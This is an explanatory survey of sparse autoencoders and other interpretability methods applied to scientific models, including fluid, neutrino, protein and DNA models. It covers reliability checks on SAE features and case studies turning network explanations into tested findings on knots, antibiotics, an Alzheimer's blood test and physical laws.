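
Walrus is a foundation model that simulates fluids and other continuous materials. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald, in *Sparse Probes, Murky Physics*, trained an SAE on one of its layers and obtained more than 20,000 features. They used enstrophy, a measure of how strongly a fluid is swirling, to decide which features to examine. They studied shear flow, in which neighbouring layers of fluid move at different speeds, because physicists understand it well.

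Some groups of SAE features played similar roles in simulations with different settings. But this pattern appeared only intermittently, and it didn't correspond neatly to the components physicists usually divide a flow into. Walrus also systematically spread energy and structures too widely in some conditions and concentrated them too much in others. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald linked some of these errors to changes in particular SAE features.

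The poor match has several possible explanations. Walrus may represent flow in an unfamiliar way, or the familiar quantities may be in a different layer. The SAE may also have split them across several features. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald leave the question open and warn that using one layer and one SAE could produce misleading patterns. Choosing SAE features by enstrophy could also miss features that track something else.

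### Neutrinos

IceCube detects neutrinos, particles that rarely interact with matter, using light sensors frozen into the Antarctic ice. When a neutrino hits something in the ice, it produces a flash of light, which the sensors record as pulses. The neural network PolarBERT turns these pulses into an activation of 256 numbers. A small final network, the direction head, uses only those numbers to estimate where the neutrino came from.

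In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026) studied PolarBERT with one million simulated events whose true directions are known. They trained the SAE on 75% of the events and split the rest into separate sets for checking its reconstructions, finding candidate concepts, validating them and testing interventions. They chose the SAE's settings by how well it worked as an SAE, whereas Simon and Zou had chosen theirs by how well the SAE matched concept labels.

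The SAE lost very little information. Replacing the activations with its reconstructions moved the predicted direction by an average of 0.65 degrees, while replacing every activation with the average one moved it by 56 degrees. So if an intervention on an SAE feature has no effect, poor reconstruction is unlikely to be the reason.

The clearest SAE feature responds to bright, clean events. A clean event has very few isolated pulses, which are pulses recorded when no neighbouring sensor detected light at nearly the same time. Such pulses are more likely to be noise. In the validation set, the feature scored 0.91 at separating these events from dim, noisy ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

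Clean events also tend to be brighter and to contain more reliable pulses, so an SAE feature could score well by tracking only one of these properties. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues therefore compared clean and noisy events that were similar in brightness, direction and number of pulses. The score fell to 0.79, still well above chance. Many other candidate features failed this kind of test. Adding fake noise pulses to an event also weakened this feature, as expected if its label is right.

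The team trained the SAE four times from different random starting points. A similar SAE feature appeared in every run and passed all the validation tests in three of them. An SAE feature for noisy events passed in only one run. Most of the 1,024 SAE features matched none of the concepts tested.

Some information was present in the activations but not in any single SAE feature. Linear probes partly predicted whether an event was long or compact, with an R² of 0.46 to 0.65, but no SAE feature passed the tests for this. The SAE on the last layer also had no feature for an event's depth in the ice, although an SAE on the second layer had one that scored 0.99.

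The researchers then removed SAE features and measured how the direction head's error changed. They kept PolarBERT the same and repeated the experiment with a second head, which they had trained on the same activations to predict the size of the direction error.

| SAE features removed | Change in direction error | Effect on predicted error (1 + degrees) |
|---|---|---|
| The one for bright, clean events | +0.03° | Multiplied by 1.36 |
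| 194 that weaken as events get noisier | −0.02° | Multiplied by 2.18 |
| 135 that strengthen as events get noisier | −0.01° | Multiplied by 0.92 |

The direction head hardly responded. Removing the SAE feature for bright, clean events affected the predicted direction about as much as removing an unrelated one, and copying its values from clean events into noisy ones didn't change the prediction. With one of the four SAEs, removing the 194 features did change the direction by about 10 degrees, but the SAE needed one of those features for accurate reconstruction.

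The error-predicting head did use the information, as a physicist would expect. Without the SAE features for clean events, it predicted larger errors, and without those for noisy events, it predicted slightly smaller ones. Whether a network uses a concept can therefore depend on which output the researcher examines. Event quality may still matter for finding the direction, because the interventions changed only the final activation, and PolarBERT's earlier layers may already have used event quality to weight the pulses.

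One SAE feature did have a large effect on direction. It gets stronger on average as events get brighter, and setting it to zero increased the error by 15 degrees for bright, clean events. But raising the feature above its natural value also increased the error, and the feature failed the test for tracking brightness specifically. The researchers think the direction head needs this value to stay in its normal range for the activation as a whole to make sense. A large increase in error after an intervention therefore doesn't show that the network uses the concept in the feature's label, in this case brightness.

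To find out what the direction head does respond to, the team calculated its sensitivity to small changes in the activation. Across all events combined, a single direction in activation space accounted for 98% of the sensitivity, but it didn't match any concept they had tested. It also described only a minority of events well, and accounted for almost none of the sensitivity in the typical event.

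The error-predicting head is useful for selecting events with accurate direction estimates. Across all events, the median direction error was 51 degrees. Keeping only the brightest 20% reduced it to 20 degrees, while keeping the 20% with the smallest predicted errors reduced it to 3.2 degrees. An ordinary linear probe trained to recognise events with large errors reached 3.4 degrees, so this accuracy didn't require an SAE. The SAE was useful for suggesting that PolarBERT contained unused information about event quality, and for checking that the new head relied on it.

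## Whether extracted concepts are real and repeatable

Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) always produces a dictionary of directions, and some of them will look meaningful even if the network has no such concepts. Researchers have therefore compared SAEs with partly random ones and retrained them to see whether the same directions reappear. Most of these tests used language models, so it is unclear how far the results apply to models of proteins or DNA.

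### Dictionaries with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on artificial data whose true concepts they knew. They represented the concepts as 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation from about 20 of them. They trained four types of SAE with the correct dictionary size and number of active directions. When some concepts were much rarer than others, all four reconstructed about 71% of the variation in the activations. But a TopK SAE recovered only 43% of the true directions, and the other three recovered 7 to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right concepts.

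For a real network, where the true concepts are unknown, the team compared ordinary SAEs with handicapped ones. They used a middle layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B and dictionaries of 73,728 directions. One handicapped SAE had a frozen decoder, which means that its directions were random and never changed. Another had a frozen encoder, so random weights determined which inputs activated each SAE feature most. A third had a "soft-frozen" decoder, whose directions could move up to about 37 degrees from their random starting points. These are the scores for one common type of SAE:

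| Version | Variation reconstructed | Detecting a concept with one SAE feature | Editing a fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Descriptions written by a language model predicted which texts would activate an SAE feature with 90% accuracy for the fully trained SAE and 88% for the soft-frozen one, compared with 50% by chance. The editing test changes SAE features to make the model say, for example, that Paris is in Japan but still say that its people speak French.

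Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these scores can't establish that an SAE has learned meaningful concepts, and they stress that they are criticizing the scores, not SAEs themselves. But their claim that the random baselines "match" trained SAEs is too strong, because it uses the best baseline for each score, and no single baseline did well on all of them. In 30 comparisons across layers and models, fully trained SAEs were significantly better at detection 21 times, at editing 20 times and at reconstruction every time.

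The soft-frozen decoder is also not fully random. A direction that moves 37 degrees from its starting point can reach an overlap of 0.6 with a real concept, while two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.02. The fully frozen decoder's detection score is harder to dismiss. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of SAE features, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance. The same problem arises when biologists search a large dictionary for the feature that best matches a database label.

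### Networks with random weights

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia language models with random numbers of the same average and spread. They then trained SAEs on the resulting activations and had a language model describe a sample of the SAE features. In the largest model, the descriptions were about as accurate for the random network as for the trained one. Accuracy fell to near chance only in a control where each word got new random numbers every time it appeared. Interpretable SAE features can therefore come from the text rather than from anything the network learned, because even a random network gives repeated words related activations.

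However, SAE features in later layers of the trained networks responded to a wider variety of words, while those in the random networks mostly responded to one word or a few at every depth. Heap and colleagues also cite two cases where trained and random networks were easy to tell apart: single-layer language models and transformers trained on chess games.

This objection is weaker for protein models. There are only 20 common amino acids, so recognising individual ones can't explain thousands of different SAE features, and the SAEs that Simon and Zou trained on a scrambled ESM-2 matched no biological labels. DNA models need the same control, especially for short motifs, because a random layer that combines neighbouring letters can respond strongly to a short string without having learned anything.

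### Different seeds, different dictionaries

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 features, on the same layer of a small Pythia model. Both used the same data in the same order but different random seeds, which set the starting weights. They paired the features of the two SAEs one to one to maximize total similarity, once by decoder direction and once by encoder direction. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings matched it to the same feature, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each, where 1 means identical. Only 42% of features were shared. For a larger SAE on the language model Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

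Across nine runs on the small model, about 35% of the SAE features in a typical run had no match in any other run. Some of these unmatched features had accurate descriptions, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, so a single run misses patterns that a person would find meaningful. The share of features that matched across runs was lower for larger dictionaries and higher after longer training. It was also lower for TopK SAEs than for SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty.

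Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each SAE feature reappeared across runs. The average was about 75%, but most features reappeared in either nearly every run or almost none. This average isn't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's figure, because Gerasimov and colleagues used a smaller dictionary and compared only decoder directions.

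The unstable SAE features had less effect on the model's predictions than the stable ones. Removing them barely changed the predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones to allow for their rarity. Many responded to word fragments or punctuation. As a group, though, they covered much the same part of activation space in every run, so they weren't just noise.

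For example, one SAE might cover a plane with three arrows at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another with arrows at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Both can reconstruct any point in the plane from positive strengths. But each arrow is 60 degrees from the nearest arrow in the other set, an overlap of only 0.5, so the matching test would find no shared features. Researchers would therefore get a repeatable result only if they reported the plane rather than individual arrows.

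An SAE feature can be useful to a scientist even if its average effect is weak. A pattern that occurs in one protein family may hardly affect a model's overall accuracy but still be the one a biologist needs.

The features an SAE learns also depend on the amount of training data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples with a reference SAE trained on 500 million activations. Reconstruction was close to the reference with 5 million activations. But for one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of features closely matched the reference at 5 million, and 29% did at 50 million. Some of the remaining mismatch may come from the instability that Paulo and Belrose found.

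Brixi and colleagues trained their Evo 2 SAE on a billion activations, but many scientific datasets are far smaller. Kendiukhov's 2,000 leukaemia cells would provide only several million activations if each contributed a few thousand genes. One cell line is less varied than internet text, so less data may be enough, but Kendiukhov would need to retrain the SAE with different seeds to find out.

### Splitting and absorption

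Changing the dictionary size also changes the concepts an SAE finds. A broad SAE feature in a small dictionary can split into several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. For example, a small dictionary for a protein model might have one SAE feature for all barrel-shaped membrane proteins, while a larger one has a separate feature for a particular receptor. Simon and Zou's three related SAE features for such proteins fit this pattern, but confirming it would require comparing dictionaries of different sizes.

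Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether a larger dictionary only adds detail. They took features from a GPT-2 SAE with a dictionary of 1,536 features and added them one at a time to an SAE with 768. Features without a close counterpart in the smaller dictionary, such as one that responded to the phrase "make sure", usually improved its reconstructions, so they contained information it lacked. Features with a close counterpart usually made the reconstructions worse, because the dictionary then counted the same information twice.

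The concepts in larger dictionaries aren't necessarily more basic either. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 directions of a large dictionary, and it broke the direction for "Einstein" into parts that included science, famous people and Germany. The second SAE explained only 55% of the variation in the directions, so the breakdown is incomplete. They found no dictionary size that gives a complete list of basic concepts, and recommended choosing the size to suit the task.

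Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose a DNA model represents every Sox2 binding site with a direction *s*, and adds a perpendicular direction *j* if an Oct4 site lies beside it. At a joint Oct4–Sox2 motif, the activation is *s + j*. An SAE could represent this with two features of strength 1, for a total of 2, or with a single feature along *s + j* of strength √2 (about 1.41). The single feature incurs a smaller sparsity penalty, and in a TopK SAE it uses one of the K allowed active features instead of two.

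The SAE may therefore learn a "joint motif" feature and keep its "Sox2 site" feature inactive at joint motifs. If 300 of 1,000 Sox2 sites belong to joint motifs, the "Sox2 site" feature has perfect precision but a recall of only 0.7. A biologist might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't detect Sox2 at those 300 sites. A linear probe trained on labelled Sox2 sites could reveal the mistake, because *s* is still present in the activations at all 1,000 sites.

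### How reliable the scores are

One SAE may score better than another by chance. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) examined six evaluations from SAEBench, the standard test suite for language-model SAEs. Chanin repeated each evaluation on the same SAE with different seeds, tracked the scores during training and, where possible, compared the scores with the ground truth on synthetic data.

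Two of the evaluations failed badly. Spurious correlation removal deletes SAE features linked to a misleading cue, such as gender in a classifier of professions, and measures how much the bias shrinks. On artificial data, it gave a perfect SAE a lower score than 11 of 35 imperfect ones. Targeted probe perturbation deletes SAE features linked to one category and checks whether the damage is limited to that category. At its standard setting, its scores barely correlated with how well the SAEs had recovered the true directions. When many SAE features were deleted, both scores fell as training went on.

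The most reliable evaluation was a version of the detection test with 113 datasets instead of five. With five datasets, two single runs had to differ by at least 0.035 before Chanin could trust the difference. Korznikov and colleagues' fully trained SAE beat the frozen decoder by only 0.03 at detection, and the difference wasn't significant in their test. The random directions may have been almost as good, or the test may have been too noisy to show how much worse they were.

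Scores based on descriptions can also miss errors when a feature rarely activates. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an SAE feature that responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles, but to only one word in 10,000. A random test sample of 1,000 words would have about a 10% chance of containing any activation, so the test could fail to show that the description "Socrates" is incomplete.

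Across hundreds of SAEs, Zhang and Wang found that the SAE features contributing most to the activations were less interpretable and more redundant than the others. An ordinary average hides this because it counts every SAE feature equally. If a few SAE features score 0.6 but supply 30% of the total activation, and thousands of others score 0.9, the ordinary average is close to 0.9, while the average weighted by activation is 0.81.

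Database labels make it easier to detect a second meaning in an SAE feature, because activations outside the labelled regions lower the feature's precision. But a feature with perfect recall can exceed the F1 cut-off of 0.5 that Simon and Zou used even if almost two thirds of its activations fall outside the label.

The number of active SAE features also involves a trade-off. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, tested whether SAE features in GPT-2 stayed active when they reworded a text without changing its meaning. Raising the TopK limit on active features from 32 to 128 improved reconstruction, but the share of rare features that stayed active fell from 0.65 to 0.50. Dictionary size made little difference. With a higher limit, rare features often only just made it into the *k* largest, so a small change in wording could push them out. A training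 method aimed at this problem raised the share by about 9 percentage points.

A comparable test for a DNA model would use the genetic code's redundancy. Several three-letter DNA sequences can encode the same amino acid, so a researcher could change the DNA without changing the protein. After such a change, an SAE feature for a protein helix should usually stay active, while one for a DNA motif might reasonably become inactive.

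### Known concepts and unknown ones

The case against SAEs became stronger in 2025, when researchers compared them with simpler methods on practical tasks. As Chanin recounts, Kantamneni and colleagues found that classifiers built on SAE features did worse than ordinary logistic regression on the original activations when labels were scarce or noisy, and when the test data differed from the training data. AxBench found that steering a language model with SAE features worked less well than prompting it or steering with the difference between two average activations. Google DeepMind researchers also reported disappointing results with SAEs on a safety-related detection task.

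The detection result is unsurprising because a probe trained on labels can use any direction in the activation space, while an SAE's directions are fixed before the user chooses a concept. The SAE also loses some information in reconstruction. The evidence on steering is more disputed, and a reply to AxBench argues that SAEs can outperform simple baselines.

Peng, Movva and colleagues state a different defence in the title of their 2025 paper, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. The distinction makes sense for science, because a biologist can't train a classifier for a pattern nobody has thought of. If the biologist already has thousands of labelled prophages, a trained classifier is the natural choice, and in Lindsey and colleagues' test it did slightly better than the prophage SAE feature.

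These reliability problems matter most when researchers use SAEs to discover new concepts. A researcher can check a splice-site feature against known splice sites, whichever seed produced it, but a supposedly new concept has no labels to check against. A convincing description is weak evidence that the concept is real, since SAEs trained on random networks can also produce features with convincing descriptions. Researchers can still use SAEs to generate hypotheses, because runs with different seeds may each find something worth testing. But since the features vary with the seed, researchers can't treat one dictionary as a complete list of the concepts a model represents.

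### Concept vectors and the choice of examples

Concept vectors depend more on the examples a researcher supplies than on the random seed. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-Based Explanations* (2023), Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues found that the choice of example dataset strongly affects the explanation of an image model.

The choice of comparison set can change a concept vector greatly, as the earlier case of enhancers with a Sox2 site shows. Suppose the first number in an activation is 1 if the sequence has a Sox2 site, and the second is 1 if it is an enhancer. Comparing enhancers that have a Sox2 site, at (1, 1), with random DNA, at (0, 0), gives the concept vector (0.71, 0.71). If the comparison set is instead enhancers without the site, at (0, 1), the vector is (1, 0).

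Now suppose the model's output depends only on whether the sequence is an enhancer, with slopes of (0, 2). The first vector gives a sensitivity of 1.41 for every input, and so a perfect TCAV score, while the second gives a sensitivity of zero. The first result would wrongly suggest that the model uses Sox2 sites. Kim and colleagues' significance test, which repeats the procedure with many random comparison sets, wouldn't detect this error, because every set of random DNA would lack the enhancer signal.

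A single vector represents a concept as a straight line, so it also cannot fully capture a concept that forms a circle, as some do in language models. The stages of cell division could form a circle in a model of cells. If a stage at angle θ has the activation (cos θ, sin θ), projecting it onto a unit vector pointing towards the stage at 0 degrees gives only cos θ. This is zero for the stages at both 90 and 270 degrees, although they are on opposite sides of the cycle. A probe with two outputs, one for cos θ and one for sin θ, would separate them.

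### A minimal protocol

Two scientific studies between them ran every check in the list below. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues tested their neutrino concepts on separate data, with matched events, four seeds and interventions, while Simon and Zou used separate test proteins, a scrambled network and a small number of interventions. A researcher who wants to claim that a scientific model contains a certain concept should do all of the following:

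1. Choose the SAE feature or concept vector, its label and its threshold on one dataset, then test them on another. Related proteins or genes should all be in the same dataset.
2. Compare inputs with and without the concept that are otherwise similar. For DNA, this means matching length, the share of Gs and Cs, and the laboratory that produced the data.
3. Train the SAE with several seeds and at least two dictionary sizes, and report how often the concept reappears and passes the same tests. If no single SAE feature reappears, check whether a group of them covers the same part of activation space. For a concept vector, change the example and comparison sets instead.
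4. Repeat the whole search on a network with random or scrambled weights. An SAE with frozen random directions, trained on the real network, is a useful second control. In each case, compare the best match with the best match from the original search, since a large dictionary will produce some good matches by chance.
5. Predict which output should change, then alter the concept inside the network and see whether it does. Compare the effect with that of random directions and unrelated SAE features of similar strength, using changes small enough to keep the activation realistic.

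## From an explanation to a tested scientific finding

A concept that passes all five of those checks still describes only the network. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) warns researchers against assuming that a mechanism in a model also exists in the world, and recommends using the model's mechanism to generate hypotheses for independent tests. "The model relies on fragment length" predicts nothing about patients, so researchers need a hypothesis specific enough to be proved false, such as "fragment length alone separates patients from healthy people in another study." Méloux and colleagues add that researchers should test an explanation against explicit alternatives and state how uncertain they are.

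Researchers have turned explanations of neural networks into tested findings in pure mathematics, drug discovery, medicine and physics. The evidence ranges from a proof to a test on 25 people.

### A theorem about knots

A mathematical knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space. Topologists tell knots apart using invariants, quantities that stay the same however the loop bends. One invariant is the signature, σ, a whole number calculated with algebra. Others come from geometry, because the space around most knots has a natural curved geometry, called hyperbolic, with definite volume and lengths. Before 2021, mathematicians knew of no relationship between the signature and this geometry.

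Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, trained a network to predict a knot's signature from about a dozen geometric invariants. On new knots it was right 78% of the time, against a baseline of 25%, and it was never off by more than 2. This suggested a relationship between the invariants and the signature but didn't show what it was.

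The team then measured how sensitive the network was to each invariant xᵢ:

rᵢ = average of |∂L/∂xᵢ| over the dataset

Here L is the loss, which measures prediction error. Taking absolute values stops positive and negative slopes from cancelling. Three numbers stood out, all describing a tube-shaped region around the knot. The surface of this region unrolls into a flat parallelogram. One side runs along the knot and has length λ. If that side lies on the horizontal axis, the other side, which runs around the knot, is represented by a complex number μ with horizontal part Re(μ) and vertical part Im(μ).

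Gradients can be misleading, so the team trained a second network on these three numbers alone. It was about as accurate as the first. The mathematicians then combined the three numbers into a new quantity, the natural slope:

slope(K) = Re(λ/μ) = λ Re(μ) / |μ|²

The slope measures how far the parallelogram is from being a rectangle. For the knot 12a52, λ is 27.7228 and μ is −1.2838 + 0.5145i, which gives a slope of −18.6. The knot's signature is −8, and twice that is −16, which is fairly close to the slope. A linear model given only the slope also reached 78% accuracy.

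The team conjectured that there are constants c₁ and c₂ such that, for every hyperbolic knot K,

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| < c₁ vol(K) + c₂

where vol(K) is the volume of the space around the knot. The conjecture fitted 1.7 million knots with up to 16 crossings and about a million larger random ones, but it was false. To look for exceptions, the team built about 36,000 unusual knots from braids, and some of them broke the rule.

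Davies, Juhász and colleagues (2021) show in *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots* how such exceptions arise when three strands of a knot that run in the same direction are given many full twists. Each full twist in one direction lowers the slope by about 9 but twice the signature by only about 8, so the gap between the two grows by about 1 with every twist, while the volume stays below a fixed limit.

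The corrected theorem adds another invariant, the injectivity radius inj(K), which is small when the space around the knot closes up tightly on itself:

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c vol(K) / inj(K)³

The mathematicians proved that some constant c makes this true for every hyperbolic knot. Their examples show that c must be at least 0.234, and they think 0.3 may be enough but haven't proved it. A test on new data could not have established that the pattern is general, since millions of knots had supported the false version.

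The sensitivity ranking was less certain than the theorem. *KAN* (2024) applied a different type of network, whose connections contain adjustable curves, to the same problem. This network reached 81.6% accuracy with about 200 adjustable parameters instead of 300,000. It depended mostly on Re(μ), whereas the original analysis had ranked Im(μ) highest. The disagreement did no harm because the formula for the slope contains both, but a researcher who had kept only the top-ranked invariant would have missed the relationship.

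### A class of antibiotics

Drug researchers can check a prediction that a compound works by buying the compound and testing it, as Wong and colleagues did in *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning* (2024). They first measured whether 39,312 compounds stopped the growth of the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* and whether the compounds harmed human cells. They trained networks on the results, then used them to predict both properties for about 12 million other compounds.

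A chemist can't see from a ranked list of compounds what the promising ones have in common. The team therefore searched each promising molecule for a "rationale", a small connected part that has high predicted activity by itself. The search removes atoms and bonds in stages, runs the network on what remains, and favours cuts that keep the prediction high. Like inserting a motif into random DNA, this tests whether the part is enough to produce a high prediction. But a fragment may be unlike any molecule in the training data, so the network's prediction for it could be wrong.

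The rationales led to the hypothesis that compounds with the same rationale would tend to have the same activity. Wong and colleagues tested 283 compounds and found that the active ones were concentrated in the classes defined by rationales. One class worked against MRSA, a form of *S. aureus* that resists many common antibiotics. It also reduced the number of bacteria in mice with MRSA infections of the skin or thigh.

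The explanation of how these compounds kill bacteria came from further laboratory work rather than from the networks, because their training data recorded only growth and toxicity. In the Broad Institute's *With AI, researchers identify a new class of antibiotic candidates*, Wong describes "pretty strong evidence" that the compounds disrupt the proton motive force, a gradient across the bacterial membrane that cells need to produce energy. They do not substantially damage human cell membranes.

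The mouse experiments justify developing the class further, but they don't show that it is safe or effective in people. They also don't show that the rationale itself causes the activity, because compounds that share it may share other structure too. A more direct test would compare molecules that differ only within the rationale.

### A blood test for Alzheimer's disease

Findings about human disease are harder to test because researchers have to find patients. This was the main limitation of a study that the companies Goodfire and Prima Mente published in January 2026. Dying cells release short pieces of DNA into the blood. Prima Mente trained a foundation model, Pleiades, on human DNA that included such fragments. The data also included methylation, a chemical tag on DNA that helps control which genes are active. The company then trained a classifier on Pleiades' activations to detect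 Alzheimer's disease, using blood samples from 81 people, about half of whom had a diagnosis.

Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* examines what this classifier relied on. Probes could read both methylation and fragment length from Pleiades' last layer. To find out which information affected the diagnosis, the researchers trained an SAE on that layer and applied gradient attribution to its features. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length.

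The researchers had expected methylation to matter most, because earlier studies had linked it to Alzheimer's. But fragment length also has a biological meaning. A fragment of about 167 letters contains the DNA wrapped around one nucleosome, plus a short linker. Cancer researchers already study fragment lengths as a way to detect tumours early.

Goodfire tested the clue by distillation, which here meant replacing the large model with a small one that used only the suspected information. The researchers calculated seven summaries of fragment length, such as the median, for each of 354 regions of the genome, giving 2,478 numbers per person. With only 81 people, many of these numbers would separate patients from controls by chance. The researchers therefore repeated the process of selecting useful numbers on 100 random resamples of the training group and kept only those selected in at least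 90 of them. A logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, then predicted the diagnosis from the eleven numbers that remained.

They tested this classifier on 25 people from a separate study and measured its performance by AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen patient a higher score than a randomly chosen person without the disease. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier has an AUROC of 1.

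| Information used | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Estimated cell types the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

The intervals are wide because the test group was small. If 12 of the 25 people had the disease, there would be 156 patient-control pairs. Moving one patient from the top of the ranking to the bottom would reverse 13 of those pairs and lower the AUROC by about 0.08.

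Fragment length probably does better than guessing, since its whole interval is above 0.5. It is less clear that it does better than methylation. Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, especially when both classifiers are scored on the same people, so it is better to estimate the difference directly. The difference is 0.23, with a rough interval of −0.09 to 0.55 if the two scores are treated as independent. Accounting for the shared test group could narrow this interval, but on these numbers Goodfire's conclusion that fragment length generalises better is plausible rather than established.

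Sample handling could be a confounder. When a tube of blood stands too long before processing, white blood cells burst and add long pieces of DNA. If patients' samples waited longer than controls' samples, fragment length would predict the diagnosis even if it had nothing to do with the disease. A second study would find the same pattern if its staff handled samples in the same way. Goodfire reduced this risk by ranking the regions within each person, which cancels any change that lengthens fragments equally everywhere, but not one that affects some regions more than others. Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length may reflect a confounder.

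The final classifier scored 0.51 on people with and without Parkinson's disease, with an interval of 0.41 to 0.62. Goodfire suggests that the signal may be specific to Alzheimer's. The result is also some evidence against a handling difference that affects all patients with brain disease. But the classifier may have failed to transfer to a different dataset.

Both companies have a commercial interest in the result. Goodfire develops interpretability tools, and Prima Mente wants to use Pleiades in diagnosis. The preprint that introduced the model, *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades*, describes the training data as proprietary, so outsiders can't easily repeat the whole analysis. But they could test the distilled classifier, because calculating its 11 numbers doesn't require Pleiades. Goodfire reported that validation in larger groups was under way.

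### Turning part of a network into an equation

Distillation can also produce a formula through symbolic regression, but the number of possible formulas grows very quickly with the number of variables. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, made the search manageable by training a network with separate parts and fitting a formula to each. If a law has two parts, each with a billion candidate formulas, searching for them separately means considering two billion formulas instead of 10¹⁸ combinations.

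They tested the method on simulated particles that obeyed known laws, such as gravity or the force of a spring:

1. They built a graph network, in which a small network called the message function takes the properties of two particles and outputs a list of numbers, the message. The messages arriving at each particle are added up, and a second small network uses the total to predict the particle's acceleration.
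2. They trained the whole network on accelerations. In one version, a penalty pushed unnecessary entries in the messages towards zero.
3. They kept the message entries that varied most and used symbolic regression to find a formula for them. The search program combined formulas at random and favoured those that were accurate and simple. They treated the second network in the same way.
4. They replaced the small networks with the formulas and readjusted the constants.

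This design resembles Newtonian mechanics, where the forces on a particle add up and the total determines its acceleration. But the training data contained no forces, and the messages didn't have to equal them. Suppose every message is AF, where F is the force and A is a matrix that mixes its components reversibly. The sum of the messages is then A times the total force, and the second network can undo the mixing. The researchers therefore checked whether a weighted sum of the true force components could predict the messages. These are some of the R² scores for particles moving in two dimensions:

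| Simulated force | 100 message entries | 100 entries with a penalty | Only two entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Springs | 0.032 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Attraction proportional to 1/r² | 0.004 | 0.990 | 0.993 |
| Electric charges | 0.016 | 0.004 | 0.947 |

Without a restriction, the strongest message entries had almost no linear relationship to the forces. The penalty solved this for springs and gravity but not for charges. The researchers could see the failure because they knew the true forces. If the law had been unknown, they would have had to choose a version in some other way.

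When the messages do match the forces, the formula can be easy for a physicist to recognise. For a spring with a natural length of 1, it should have the form (aΔx + bΔy)(1 − 1/r), where Δx and Δy are the horizontal and vertical distances between the particles, r is the total distance, and a and b are constants. This is a weighted sum of the two components of the spring force.

Much of the physics was already built into the network's design, in which particles act on each other in pairs, the same rule applies to every pair, and the effects add up. The orbital transformer had none of these assumptions built in, and symbolic regression on its force predictions gave a different formula for each sample. In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2023), Lemos and colleagues used a graph network to analyse 30 years of motion of the sun, planets and large moons. They recovered Newton's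 law of gravitation and the masses of the bodies, but they had built in Newton's second and third laws of motion, so the only law they discovered was how the force depends on mass and distance.

Cranmer and colleagues also applied their method to a problem with no known formula. Using a detailed simulation of dark matter, they predicted the density of a clump from the properties of nearby clumps. The new formula was more accurate than the network on data outside the training range.

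One possible reason is that networks built with ReLU extrapolate in straight lines. Suppose such a network learns a 1/r² attraction perfectly at distances of up to 3. At r = 3 the force is 0.111 and is falling by 0.074 per unit of distance. Beyond that, the network's predicted force keeps falling in a straight line, reaching zero at 4.5 and then turning into repulsion, while the formula 1/r² remains correct at any distance. No theory explains the dark-matter formula, and it still needs testing against the real universe because its training and test data both came from a simulation.

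In all these examples, people designed the network's structure. *Teaching AI to build scientific models* (Macke, Gedon and Wahl, 2026) describes a three-step programme for constraining, building and interpreting scientific models with AI. If AI systems choose more of a model's structure, researchers will need to examine those choices as closely as the final formula, since the structure can contain much of the answer.

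### What made these clues testable

In each case, a few quantities held the important information. The three knot invariants combined into one slope, a class of antibiotics shared one molecular fragment, and the Alzheimer's classifier needed 11 numbers. Researchers can check early whether a problem is this simple by training a small model on only the suspected inputs. If the knot network had relied on many weak influences, its accuracy would have fallen when the team kept only three inputs.

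The strength of the evidence depended more on how easily a finding could be tested independently than on the interpretability method. The knot researchers used the plain gradient, one of the simplest and most criticised attribution methods, but they could generate thousands of new knots by computer and then prove a theorem. Although Goodfire used a much newer method, each new data point required a blood sample from another person and a reliable diagnosis.

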